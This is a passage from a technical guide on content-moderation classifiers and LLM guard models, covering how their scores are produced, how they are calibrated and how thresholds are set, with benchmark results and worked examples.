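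Chegini and colleagues compared scores from logits with stated confidence using QwQ-32B, a general-purpose model, on nine sets of prompts and responses labeled for safety. They asked the model for a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100, then set each threshold so that the false positive rate was at most 1%. When the model answered directly, average recall was 30.6% with logit scores and 10.0% with stated confidence, which had zero recall on five of the nine sets. The two methods still ranked the texts similarly overall, with a rank correlation of 0.86, so stated confidence did worse mostly at strict thresholds.

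Training can make stated ratings more useful. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, wanted a score for severity, which a probability for "unsafe" doesn't measure. They had a large language model rate texts from 0 to 100 using written criteria, with 20 points for each of five levels of severity, and trained a smaller model to reproduce the ratings and the reasons for them. They then trained it further with a reward that included this term:

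reward = 2 − 4 × |stated rating − target| / largest possible error

With a target of 70, the largest possible error is 70, so a rating of 60 earns a reward of 1.43 and a rating of 0 earns −2. Ratings closer to the target therefore earn more, which a right-or-wrong reward wouldn't ensure. But the model has to write out its reasons before each rating, which takes time.

Replacing the layer that produces logits with a classification head lets a language model output scores directly, without generating text, as in OpenAI's 2022 moderation classifier. Iris Content Guard, released by the AI company Reflection in November 2026, has one head for users' requests and another for a chatbot's responses. Each produces 14 scores, one per category of harm, after a single pass through the network. Ovalle and colleagues trained it partly on yes-or-no labels and partly on probabilities from larger models.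 The probabilities likely help it give intermediate scores, as training on the fraction of raters who find a text offensive does.

A probe is even smaller. It is a simple classifier that takes as input a language model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text, and leaves the model unchanged. If the chatbot has already computed the activations, running a probe takes almost no extra computation, but the operator needs access to the chatbot's internals and usually has to train a new probe when the model changes.

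Ovalle and colleagues used probes to decide how much of a 32-layer model to keep for Iris. They trained one at every layer and measured the area under the ROC curve where the false positive rate is below 10%, scaled so that 1 is perfect. The probes scored 0.770 for requests and 0.619 for responses at layer 18, compared with 0.696 and 0.512 at the last layer. The information a filter needs was therefore easier to extract partway through the network than at the end, so the developers discarded the last 14 layers.

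Their comparison of complete scorers shows both cost and precision. Each model's threshold let it flag at most 5% of safe items.

| Scorer | Where the score comes from | Tokens written | Computation (Iris = 1) | Recall, requests | Recall, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | classification head | 0 | 1.0 | 78.6% | 93.2% |
| Shieldstral | label logits | 1 | 2.0 | 40.4% | 65.7% |
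| Qwen3Guard 8B | label logits | 12 | 2.8 | 45.2% | 65.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | label logits after reasoning | 1,758 | 3.0 | 66.1% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | label logits after reasoning | 627 | 5.3 | 46.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | label logits after reasoning | 766 | 14.2 | 66.1% | 39.5% |

The test covers topics from fraud to biological weapons. In its hate and harassment category, which is the closest to offensiveness, Iris caught 85% of requests and 95% of responses, compared with 79% and 81% for the best other model in each case.

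Iris had an advantage because Reflection built the test around the same policy that it had trained Iris to apply. On four public collections of requests with their original labels, Iris had an average F1 of 0.816 and Shieldstral 0.819. The large differences in the table therefore come from both the use of a classification head and training on the test's policy.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, score text in a different way. They hide some of its words and measure how well a model can fill them in, first when told that the text is unsafe and then when told that it is safe. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

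score = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe)

A positive score means that the "unsafe" label fits the words better. The method takes six passes per text because it tests each label with three random selections of hidden words.

Lek and colleagues designed their guard model to keep one alarming phrase from deciding the verdict. When they revealed prompts to conventional guard models a little at a time, the scores often jumped to near certainty at a phrase such as "credit card details," and moving the phrase could reverse the verdict. Their model's scores rose more gradually. Its average F1 on six public datasets was 0.849, only slightly above the 0.848 of WildGuard, an older guard model.

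### Guard models in late 2026

Most guard models check for unsafe content in general, with hate or harassment as one category among several. The table lists the main families and some newer models. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, which are the numbers a model learns during training.

| Model | Developer | Size | Output | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12 | label | its own by default, replaceable |
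| ShieldGemma | Google | 2, 9 or 27 | score | adjustable in the prompt |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 0.6, 4 or 8 | one of three labels | built in |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20 or 120 | reasoning, then label | written in the prompt |
| Nemotron-3.5-Safety | Nvidia | 4 | label, with optional reasoning | adjustable in the prompt |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | IBM | 8 | judgment against given criteria | written in the prompt |
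| Shieldstral | Mistral | 3 | score | written in the prompt |
| Iris Content Guard | Reflection | 29 | 14 scores | built in |

A "label" in the table describes the model's normal output, but an operator with access to the logits can still use them to compute a score. Sources differ on some entries in the last column. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) lists Llama Guard 4 as a model whose policy isn't meant to change. According to *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Llama Guard 4 applies the categories it learned in training unless the developer supplies others, which some software allows. *Shieldstral* counts ShieldGemma as adjustable, while *RePolicy* (2026) groups it with models that have predefined categories.

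Lek and colleagues compared several of the older families on the same six collections. Qwen3Guard 8B ranked texts best, with an average precision of 0.94, just ahead of WildGuard at 0.93. Several other guard models also did better than ShieldGemma 9B, at 0.88, and Llama Guard 4, at 0.84. A larger model wasn't always better, as ShieldGemma 27B reached only 0.72.

Good ranking also didn't guarantee good decisions at a threshold of 0.5. On one collection of responses, ShieldGemma 2B had an average precision of 0.91 but an F1 of 0.26, so it ordered the texts well but 0.5 was the wrong cutoff for its scores. The order of the models changed again on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "how to kill a mosquito." Llama Guard 4 correctly accepted 93% of them, ShieldGemma 9B 90% and Qwen3Guard 8B 80%.

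### Writing the policy in the prompt

An operator who puts a policy in the prompt can change what counts as offensive by editing a paragraph. If the policy prohibits only insults, "That was a damn good film" should get a low score. If the policy also prohibits profanity, the sentence should get a high score. The operator could also explain that "lanterns" is a coded slur, which most of the raters in the earlier example didn't know. Adding a line about backhanded compliments might change the logits for the remark about being almost clever to 1.3 for "safe" and 1.9 for "unsafe," raising its score from 0.31 to 0.65.

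The model has to read the policy as well as the statement, which adds computation, although software can process the policy once and reuse the result. A more serious problem is that a model trained to recognize unsafe text may answer "unsafe" to anything bad, even if the policy doesn't cover it. *SingGuard* (2026) presents another guard of this kind, which must therefore base its verdict on the policy supplied with the text.

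Shieldstral addresses the problem through its training examples, each of which pairs a text with one yes-or-no question. The score comes from the logits for "yes" and "no." The same text appears with different questions, so the model can't answer them all correctly just by detecting that the text is harmful. For example, the correct answer for a message encouraging someone to set fire to a house while people sleep is "yes" when the question is about encouraging violence and "no" when it is about a related category that doesn't apply.

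Calvi and colleagues wrote new categories and had language models generate pairs of texts. For a question about physical violence, one text in a pair described violence and the other described a kidnapping, which should get a "no." A version of their model, Shieldstral, trained only on publicly available safety data had a precision of 91% on their validation set but a recall of just 46%. Adding 4.4 million generated examples to the training data raised recall to 95% and lowered precision to 76%. Combining the weights of several trained versions gave a better balance, with a precision of 92% and a recall of 86%. On the final test, Shieldstral had an F1 of 0.913. The much larger gpt-oss-safeguard 20B reached 0.941, but it wrote a long chain of reasoning for each answer.

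Those questions were short and each concerned one category. Ovalle and colleagues gave the same two models a full policy with 14 categories, and on requests Shieldstral had an F1 of only 0.735 and gpt-oss-safeguard 20B only 0.765. Three general-purpose models given the same policy scored between 0.861 and 0.885. Training a model as a guard therefore doesn't guarantee that it will apply a new policy better than a general-purpose model. An operator who edits the policy needs to test the result on labeled examples, just as after retraining a classifier.

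### The same text, scored by Llama Guard and Perspective

Guard models and older classifiers can disagree completely about a text because they detect different things. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), a study of toxic output from language models, includes an early comparison of the scores that Perspective and the first version of Llama Guard gave to English prompts and the models' continuations. The scores had a correlation of 0.78, so the two tools usually agreed on which texts were worse.

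The researchers also published some of the texts on which the tools differed most:

| Text | Llama Guard | Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| A link to more videos, following a description of pornography | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Advice on buying marijuana seeds | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| A diary entry about a terrible day, full of swearing | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| A profane joke about Christmas | 0.01 | 0.94 |

Two filters with thresholds of 0.5 would make opposite decisions about all four examples. The advice on marijuana is polite, but Llama Guard's policy covered controlled substances. The diary entry is crude but not dangerous. In the first example, the model's continuation only invited the reader to click a link, which looks harmless without the text before it. Perspective probably scored that continuation alone, while Llama Guard can judge a response together with its prompt.

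Jain and colleagues picked these cases for their large differences and had no human labels to show which tool was right. They concluded that Perspective was better at finding explicit toxicity and derogatory language, and Llama Guard at finding subtle unsafe content. An operator who replaces Perspective with a guard model and keeps its default policy may therefore start showing users abuse that the old filter withheld, even if the new model is more capable. With a guard that accepts a written policy, the operator can avoid this by asking about insults directly.

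### Reasoning before the verdict

Some guard models write out their reasoning before giving a label. This can help with a statement whose meaning depends on context, and it leaves an explanation that a human reviewer can read. Chegini and colleagues found that this reasoning can also make the scores much less useful to a filter that must keep its false positive rate very low.

Researchers trained Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, on a public dataset of safety judgments with written reasoning. They then ran it on nine collections of prompts and responses in two ways, reading the logits for "Safe" and "Unsafe" either immediately or after the model completed its reasoning.

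| Average over nine collections | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| Recall at a 5% false positive rate | 46.0% | 62.6% |
| Recall at a 3% false positive rate | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Recall at a 0.1% false positive rate | 3.7% | 19.8% |

Reasoning improved accuracy on six of the nine collections and on average, but at a 1% false positive rate the model caught only about a third as many unsafe texts with reasoning as without it. Suppose a filter with these rates checks 100,000 statements, of which 1,000 are offensive. Either version would wrongly flag up to 990 acceptable statements, but the filter would catch 400 offensive ones without reasoning and 138 with it.

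The distribution of the scores explains this result. With reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even for texts the model got wrong. Without reasoning, more scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7. To see how this happened, the researchers interrupted the reasoning after every token and read the logits. The unsafe score of one harmless prompt rose from 0.09 to 0.99, and the average score for texts that became false positives also rose steadily as the reasoning continued. The reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model generates the label, so the logits give the other label little probability.

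At the default threshold of 0.5, the reasoning version wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe texts. To meet a 1% limit, the operator has to raise the threshold, and because many of the wrongly flagged texts have scores near 1, the higher threshold also misses many unsafe texts. Computing the scores to more decimal places doesn't solve this. Chegini and colleagues plotted the scores as log-odds, which spreads out the values near 0 and 1, and found that reasoning had pushed more safe texts into the extreme high range, where they overlapped with the unsafe ones.

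Ovalle and colleagues' results show that recall can fall sharply when the limit on false positives is tightened. By default, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash flagged 8.6% of safe requests. With a limit of 10%, it caught 87.3% of harmful requests, almost as many as Iris, but with a limit of 5% it caught only 46.6%. The 5% limit was below the model's default false positive rate, so the operator had to remove some flags, and the model's scores gave little help in deciding which ones.

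How much reasoning lowers recall at a 1% false positive rate depends on the model and its training. Before the extra training, Llama-3-8B had a recall of 29.5% with reasoning and 31.8% without. Training lowered recall with reasoning to 13.8% and raised recall without it to 40.0%, so most of the gap appeared during training. Three models designed for reasoning also had lower recall at this rate when they reasoned. QwQ-32B's recall, for example, fell from 31.7% to 8.1% with reasoning, while its accuracy hardly changed.

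More reasoning isn't always worse, however. In Ovalle and colleagues' test, Qwen3.8-27B caught more at its low reasoning setting than at a high one, but GLM-5.3-Flash caught more at the high one. Reasoning can even help at a strict limit if the model already rarely raises false alarms. Chegini and colleagues also tested whether models could detect answers that a source document didn't support. On a set of COVID-19 questions, QwQ-32B with reasoning wrongly flagged only 2.4% of good answers at the default threshold. Its recall at a 1% limit was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without.

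The proposed remedy is to run the model with and without reasoning and average the two scores. Suppose two statements both score 0.99 with reasoning but 0.40 and 0.85 without it. Their averages are about 0.70 and 0.92, so a threshold can now separate them. On the COVID-19 questions, averaging raised recall to 79.2%, higher than either method alone.

Averaging helped less with safety judgments. Qwen2.5-7B, tested without extra training, had a recall of 21.7% with reasoning, 33.5% without reasoning and 34.3% with the average, and its accuracy was about 79% each way. For the larger Qwen2.5-32B, averaging gave a recall of 33.0%, less than the 36.1% it reached without reasoning. The researchers didn't report averaged scores for the fine-tuned classifier that fell to 13.8%, where averaging would matter most. Averaging also takes slightly more computation than reasoning alone, so it makes sense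 mainly for an operator who already uses reasoning.

Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% on a collection of chatbot conversations. The instruction improved the reasoning versions more than the direct ones, but the direct versions still did better overall at the 1% limit.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) found the same problem in guards that read both images and text. Na built ResponseGuard, a vision-language model that produces one score in a single pass, and compared it with a reasoning guard, GuardReasoner-VL. The reasoning guard wrote about 238 tokens and took 10 seconds per verdict, while ResponseGuard took 68 milliseconds. ResponseGuard also scored slightly higher on chatbot responses, with an F1 of 0.773 against 0.766. The reasoning guard gave 99.8% of its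 scores at 0 or 1, and at a 1% false positive rate it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

Na also had the reasoning guard write new reasoning for the same inputs. Its verdict changed in only 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases, which suggests that the reasoning often justified a decision the model would have reached anyway. The two guards have different base models and training objectives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The reasoning guard was still better at judging users' prompts, with an F1 of 0.787 against 0.759, mostly because of its lead on images. Na recommends a single-pass guard for every response and a slower reasoning model for prompts whose intent is unclear.

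## Turning scores into probabilities

A threshold of 0.7 has no fixed meaning, because two scorers can rank the same statements identically but give them very different scores. If we square the scores of the six sentences from the first example, the insult about the idiot drops from 0.94 to 0.88, the remark about the villagers from 0.78 to 0.61 and the praise for the film from 0.74 to 0.55. The order doesn't change, so the ROC curve stays the same, but a filter with a threshold of 0.7 now flags one sentence instead of three.

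Scores can be read as probabilities if the scorer is calibrated for the collection of text, meaning that about 70% of the statements it scores at 0.7 are offensive, about 20% of those it scores at 0.2, and so on. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, applied Perspective to tweets sent to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election. They found that a score of about 0.7 corresponded to a probability of only 0.2 that most raters would call the tweet toxic. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) report in *Toxic Bias* that researchers who use Perspective generally set their cutoff between 0.5 and 0.7, and warn that the score has no meaning in absolute terms.

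### Measuring calibration

To check calibration, an operator needs labeled statements held out from the scorer's training data. The operator sorts them into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with the share of its statements that are offensive. A reliability diagram plots that share against the average score. A calibrated scorer's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean that the scores are too high.

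Here are invented results for 1,000 statements:

| Scores | Statements | Average score | Offensive statements | Share offensive | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 600 | 0.05 | 12 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 150 | 0.30 | 15 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.50 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 100 | 0.70 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 50 | 0.90 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the statements:

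ECE = Σ (statements in bin / all statements) × |share offensive − average score|

In this example, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.20, or 0.118. The gap around a threshold of 0.7 is much larger, at 0.30, but the average is low because most statements are in the lowest bin, where the gap is only 0.03. A low ECE doesn't make a scorer useful. Since 122 of the 1,000 statements are offensive, a scorer that gave every statement 0.122 would have an ECE of zero, but its scores couldn't distinguish offensive statements from the rest.

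Researchers who study guard models usually calculate expected calibration error (ECE) from the model's confidence in its verdict. An offensiveness score of 0.1 counts as 0.9 confidence in "acceptable," and the researchers compare that confidence with how often the verdict is right. The result can differ from the ECE of the offensiveness score.

A random sample usually contains too few high scores to fill the upper bins. Vidgen and colleagues therefore took 50 tweets from each 0.05-wide band of scores. Wu and Resnick (2024) explain in *Calibrate-Extrapolate* that this doesn't distort the reliability diagram because the texts within each band are still chosen at random. To calculate ECE or prevalence from such a sample, the operator has to weight each band by how often its scores occur in the full stream of text.

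### Three ways to recalibrate

Recalibration leaves the scorer alone and converts its scores with a function fitted to labeled text. The simplest method, temperature scaling, starts from the log-odds of the score, z = log(s / (1 − s)), and divides them by a single number, the temperature T:

new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

A statement with log-odds of 4 has a score of 0.98. With a temperature of 2, its log-odds fall to 2 and its score to 0.88. Temperatures above 1 move every score toward 0.5, which helps if the scorer is overconfident, and temperatures below 1 move scores away from 0.5. A program picks the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on the labeled texts.

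Dividing all the log-odds by the same positive number keeps the statements in order and doesn't change the sign of any log-odds, so a threshold of 0.5 flags the same statements as before. A threshold of 0.9 now flags only statements with an original score of at least 0.988, so it no longer flags the statement that moved from 0.98 to 0.88. To keep flagging the same statements, an operator has to lower the threshold from 0.9 to 0.75.

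Temperature scaling can't correct scores that are too high throughout, like those in the table. It leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, although only 20% of the statements scored near 0.5 were offensive. A temperature of 2 would also raise a score of 0.3 to 0.40, when the correct probability was 0.10.

Platt scaling can handle this case because it also shifts the scores. In its original form it fits a logistic regression to the scorer's raw output. Applied to log-odds, it is:

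new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(az + b)))

With b = 0 and a = 1/T, this is temperature scaling. For the table, a = 1 and b = −1.25 work well, turning 0.3 into 0.11, 0.5 into 0.22, 0.7 into 0.40 and 0.9 into 0.72. Any positive a keeps the scores in the same order, but a threshold of 0.5 now flags fewer statements, because only those with an original score of about 0.78 or higher reach it.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. It goes through the labeled statements in order of score, and wherever a group has a smaller share of offensive statements than the group below it, it assigns both groups their combined average. If 25% of 100 statements near 0.5 were offensive but only 15% of 100 statements near 0.6, all 200 would get a probability of 0.20. The resulting staircase-shaped curve can follow any rising shape, but it takes more labels to fit well,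 and a threshold can no longer separate statements on the same step.

Vidgen and colleagues compared isotonic regression with a smooth curve that also showed how uncertain the fit was, and the two gave similar results. They fitted the smooth curve to 80% of their labeled tweets and tested it on the rest. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, fell from 0.25 to 0.06. After 1,000 labels, adding more brought only small improvements.

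Because the labels come from people, a calibrated score is a probability that particular raters would object. Of the five raters in the Perspective sample, one called 12 of the 1,000 tweets toxic and another called 103. The researchers calibrated to the majority vote, but Perspective's scores were far too high when compared with each rater's labels.

Recalibration also can't make a weak scorer better at separating offensive text from acceptable text. When Vidgen and colleagues recalibrated Davidson and colleagues' hate speech classifier on election tweets, no score corresponded to a probability of hate above 0.4, so a filter set to flag tweets that were more likely hateful than not would have flagged none.

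### Correcting for prevalence

A scorer that is calibrated on one collection can be badly wrong on another simply because offensive text is rarer there. Bayes' rule gives the size of the error. If π is the prevalence, the odds that a statement with score s is offensive are:

P(offensive | s) / P(acceptable | s) = [P(s | offensive) / P(s | acceptable)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The first bracket compares how often offensive and acceptable statements get this score, and the second contains the prevalence. In a collection that is half offensive, the second bracket equals 1. For a scorer calibrated on that collection, the first bracket must therefore equal s / (1 − s). Putting this into the formula gives the odds for text with a different prevalence:

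new odds = [s / (1 − s)] × [π / (1 − π)]

If 2% of text is offensive, a score of 0.7 gives new odds of 2.33 × 0.0204, or 0.0476. Dividing by 1.0476 converts these odds to a probability of about 4.5%, compared with 70% in the balanced collection.

Counting statements gives the same answer. Suppose the balanced collection has 5,000 offensive and 5,000 acceptable statements, and that 70 of the offensive ones and 30 of the acceptable ones score about 0.7. At the same rates, 10,000 statements of which 200 are offensive would include about 3 offensive statements with that score and 59 acceptable ones. A statement in this second group would need a balanced score of 0.991 to have a 70% chance of being offensive. These counts cover only statements that score about 0.7. A filter that flags everything from 0.7 up would have higher precision, because it also flags statements with higher scores.

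If the calibration collection isn't balanced, the operator also divides by that collection's prevalence odds. In log-odds, the whole correction adds or subtracts one constant, so it only shifts the intercept in Platt scaling. It requires an estimate of prevalence but no new labels.

The correction assumes that offensive statements get the same mix of scores in both collections, and that acceptable statements do too. This assumption fails if, for example, the calibration collection contained crude insults and the chatbot produces veiled ones that score lower. Wu and Resnick contrast it with the assumption that a statement with a given score is equally likely to be offensive in both collections, and only the number of statements at each score changes. When the share of offensive statements changes, the two assumptions lead to different answers.

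Wu and Resnick simulated what happens when a researcher estimating prevalence picks the wrong assumption. In one simulation with a weak classifier, each score kept its probability and 33% of the items were positive, but a method that assumed a stable mix of scores estimated 98%. With a strong classifier, the same mistake gave an estimate of 63% when the true figure was 60%. An operator who labels a sample from the filter's own traffic doesn't have to choose between the assumptions, and Wu and Resnick say that estimating prevalence without such labels is never safe.

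### Was Perspective calibrated?

Researchers disagree about whether Perspective's scores are calibrated. Gehman and colleagues wrote that Jigsaw had calibrated the scorer with isotonic regression, so they read its score as a probability of toxicity and labeled text toxic if it scored 0.5 or higher. Hartmann and colleagues call the scores uncalibrated. According to the Jigsaw documentation they cite, the company normalized the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic.

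A score calibrated on a balanced collection, where half the texts are toxic, is a probability only for text drawn from a similar collection. With a correction for prevalence, a score of 0.5 means that a text is exactly as likely to be toxic as one picked at random. If 2% of texts are toxic, a text that scores 0.5 has a 2% chance of being toxic, so Gehman and colleagues' cutoff of 0.5 doesn't separate texts that are probably toxic from texts that probably aren't.

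Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective against their own judgments of 100 web documents and 100 texts generated by GPT-2. They agreed with it on 88% of the documents and 80% of the generated texts, and the correlations were 0.83 and 0.65. This is decent evidence that Perspective ranked texts sensibly, but not that its scores were calibrated, because halving every score would leave the correlations unchanged.

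To test calibration, Wu and Resnick had American raters label about 1,150 comments on news stories from each of Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, using Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity. On all three sites, fewer than half of the comments that scored 0.5 were toxic. The calibration curves also differed by site. At a score of 0.5, a YouTube comment was more likely to be toxic than a Reddit or Twitter comment. A single curve for all text can therefore be wrong for a particular source, and likewise for a particular dialect or language.

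In May 2022 Perspective began giving many comments much lower scores. The new scores were still too high, but by less than before. Any site that kept the same threshold would have started flagging fewer comments, even if its users wrote the same way as before.

Prevalence probably doesn't account for all of the error. Prevalence alone could make a score of 0.7 mean a 0.2 probability of toxicity on the UK election tweets only if about 10% of all the tweets were toxic. The real share was probably much lower. No rater called more than 103 of the 1,000 sampled tweets toxic, and the sample deliberately included far more high-scoring tweets than candidates normally received. One candidate got 3,700 tweets during the campaign, and only ten scored above 0.7. The prevalence correction would have made the probability for a score of 0.7 too low, while Gehman and colleagues' reading made it much too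 high. For setting a threshold, the safer account is Hartmann and colleagues', in which a Perspective score isn't a usable probability without labels from the text in question.

### Calibration of guard models

A different problem with guard models is that most of their scores are close to 0 or 1. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them on twelve benchmarks. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for user prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% for chatbot responses, from MD-Judge. The researchers regard anything above 10% as poor. Several models, including WildGuard, made most of their predictions with at least 90% confidence.

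Guard models that classified text accurately were sometimes poorly calibrated. On prompts written to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%. Calibration also depended on which chatbot had written the text. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% on Qwen's responses and 39.4% on Zephyr's, so an operator who changes the chatbot may need to recalibrate the guard.

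Liu and colleagues fitted temperatures on one benchmark and applied them to the others, since an operator may have no suitable labeled data. The gains were mostly small. The original Llama Guard's average ECE on responses fell from 22.7% to 19.4%, while MD-Judge's rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labels. It measures the guard's bias toward one verdict on a blank input, then adjusts later scores to offset it. Llama Guard 2 gave a single space a 98.9% probability of being safe. The adjustment reduced that model's average ECE on prompts from 22.9% to 20.0%, but it nearly tripled MD-Judge's average ECE on responses, from 11.4% to 33.3%.

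In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) obtained much larger gains from temperature scaling. The benchmark, from September 2026, combines about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety datasets. Hu tested six general-purpose language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and four guard models on the same items. All six general-purpose models were overconfident, and fitting one temperature per model cut their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Hu fitted each temperature on half the items and tested it on the other half, so the two sets were alike. This similarity probably explains much of the difference from Liu and colleagues' results, and it suggests that operators should recalibrate on their own traffic.

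The temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. At 9.0, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.61, and a threshold of 0.9 flags almost nothing. The recalibrated scores are also calibrated for a collection in which half the text is harmful. If only 2% were harmful, a text with a recalibrated score of 0.9 would have about a 16% probability of being harmful after correcting for prevalence.

A model's expected calibration error (ECE) was a poor guide to which mistakes it made. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged 10% and missed 54%. For example, Llama flagged a person's remark that coming out to their parents had been hard but freeing, and OLMo accepted "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools." OLMo had the lowest ECE of the models in the main ranking, at 0.127, compared with 0.368 for Llama. Temperature scaling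 changed none of these decisions because it doesn't move any score across 0.5.

The four guards wrongly flagged fewer harmless items than the general-purpose models did on average, and they were better calibrated. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because the datasets included kinds of harm that their policies don't cover. Two small commercial models also had higher miss rates than false alarm rates: 19% versus 10% for GPT-5.4 mini, and 25% versus 6% for GPT-4.1 mini.

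### Sending uncertain cases to people

An operator can have people review the statements on which the model is least confident and apply the filter automatically to the rest. Hu measured the error rate among the automatic decisions when people reviewed the least confident half. For Qwen2.5-32B, it fell from 13.6% to 4.4%, and for Gemma-2-9B from 17.3% to 8.4%. For OLMo, it was still 24.7%, because many of the model's mistakes were among its most confident answers.

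Temperature scaling does not change these results, because the least confident half contains the same statements before and after scaling. It does matter if the operator refers every statement that scores between, say, 0.3 and 0.7 to reviewers. With an overconfident model, few statements fall in that range, and a temperature above 1 moves more statements into it. The operator then needs more reviewers or a narrower range.

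### Good calibration with poor ranking

Hu found that stated confidence on a scale from 1 to 10 was better calibrated than the probabilities from the logits for all six general-purpose models. Llama's ECE, for example, was 0.189 with stated confidence and 0.368 with logits. Yet the logits separated right answers from wrong ones better for every model. Both results are possible because calibration depends on how often statements with similar scores are right, while separating right from wrong depends on which statements score higher.

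Stated ratings can be perfectly calibrated and still have too many ties for a threshold to work under a strict limit on false positives, which probably explains their zero recall on some of Chegini and colleagues' test sets. Suppose a model gives its highest rating, 0.9, to 100 statements, of which 90 are offensive. The rating is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold low enough to flag one of these statements flags all 100. If the test set has 500 acceptable statements, the ten rated 0.9 are 2% of them, which exceeds a 1% limit on false positives. Suppose the logit scores for the same 100 statements run from 0.95 to 0.9999. These scores are too high on average, but if 80 offensive statements and only five acceptable ones score above 0.99, a threshold of 0.99 catches those 80 and meets the limit.

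Temperature or Platt scaling can correct the logit scores without changing their order, but recalibrating the stated confidence ratings cannot add ranking information they lack. Operators who can read the logits should therefore recalibrate the logit scores, and use stated confidence only when the provider hides the logits.

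## Choosing the threshold

Choosing a threshold means deciding which mistakes to accept, and common rules can produce very different thresholds for the same scorer. The table shows the results of five thresholds on the 1,000 invented statements from the calibration example, of which 122 are offensive and 878 acceptable. The last column gives a weighted total of the mistakes, counting each false positive as 1 and each miss as 9.

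| Threshold | Flagged | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | Recall minus false positive rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0.22 | 0 | 878 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 90% | 33% | 0.42 | 0.57 | 398 |
| 0.4 | 250 | 78% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 398 |
| 0.6 | 150 | 61% | 9% | 0.55 | 0.53 | 498 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 29% | 2% | 0.41 | 0.27 | 798 |

An operator who wants the highest F1 would choose a threshold of 0.6, and one who wants the largest gap between recall and the false positive rate would choose 0.4. An operator with a 5% limit on false positives would choose 0.8. Thresholds of 0.2 and 0.4 tie for the lowest total cost.

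### The default of 0.5

Many developers set the threshold at 0.5 because it is the middle of the scale. This is the right choice if the scores are calibrated and withholding an acceptable statement is as bad as letting an offensive one through, because a statement scoring above 0.5 is then more likely to be offensive than not. Often neither condition holds. In the example, only 20% of the statements scoring near 0.5 are offensive, so flagging them withholds four acceptable statements for every offensive one.

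For other scorers, 0.5 is too high. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested guard models on 21,640 prompts and responses in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, all written or checked by native speakers. For ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, F1 peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 and fell at higher thresholds. Llama Guard 3 ranked the benchmark's general prompts well, with an average precision of about 0.94 in English and 0.90 in the other languages, but it classified as safe 41% of the harmful prompts that had received safe responses.

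Changing the threshold made little difference for Gemma 3 27B, a general-purpose model that Tasawong and colleagues also tested. It tended to flag too much at every setting, so an operator would have to change the model or its instructions instead.

### Maximum F1 and Youden's index

Choosing the threshold with the highest F1 seems neutral because F1 combines precision and recall. It can be written as:

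F1 = 2 × offensive statements flagged / (statements flagged + offensive statements)

Flagging one more statement adds 1 to the bottom of this fraction. If the statement has probability p of being offensive, it adds 2p to the top on average. F1 therefore rises only if 2p exceeds the current F1, so for calibrated scores the best threshold is half the highest F1. In the example, the highest F1 is 0.55, so the cutoff is a probability of 0.28. The statements scoring between 0.6 and 0.8 have a 40% chance of being offensive and are worth flagging, while those between 0.4 and 0.6 have a 20% chance and are not.

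This makes the threshold depend on the scorer's quality. If a weak scorer's highest F1 is 0.2, the rule flags any text with at least a 10% chance of being offensive, even though nobody has decided that misses matter more than false positives.

The best threshold also depends on how common offensive text is. If half the statements in the example were offensive, and the distribution of scores within each group stayed the same, F1 would peak at a threshold of 0.2 instead of 0.6. Many benchmarks contain roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts, so the threshold with the best F1 on such a benchmark will usually flag too much in ordinary traffic, where offensive text is rarer.

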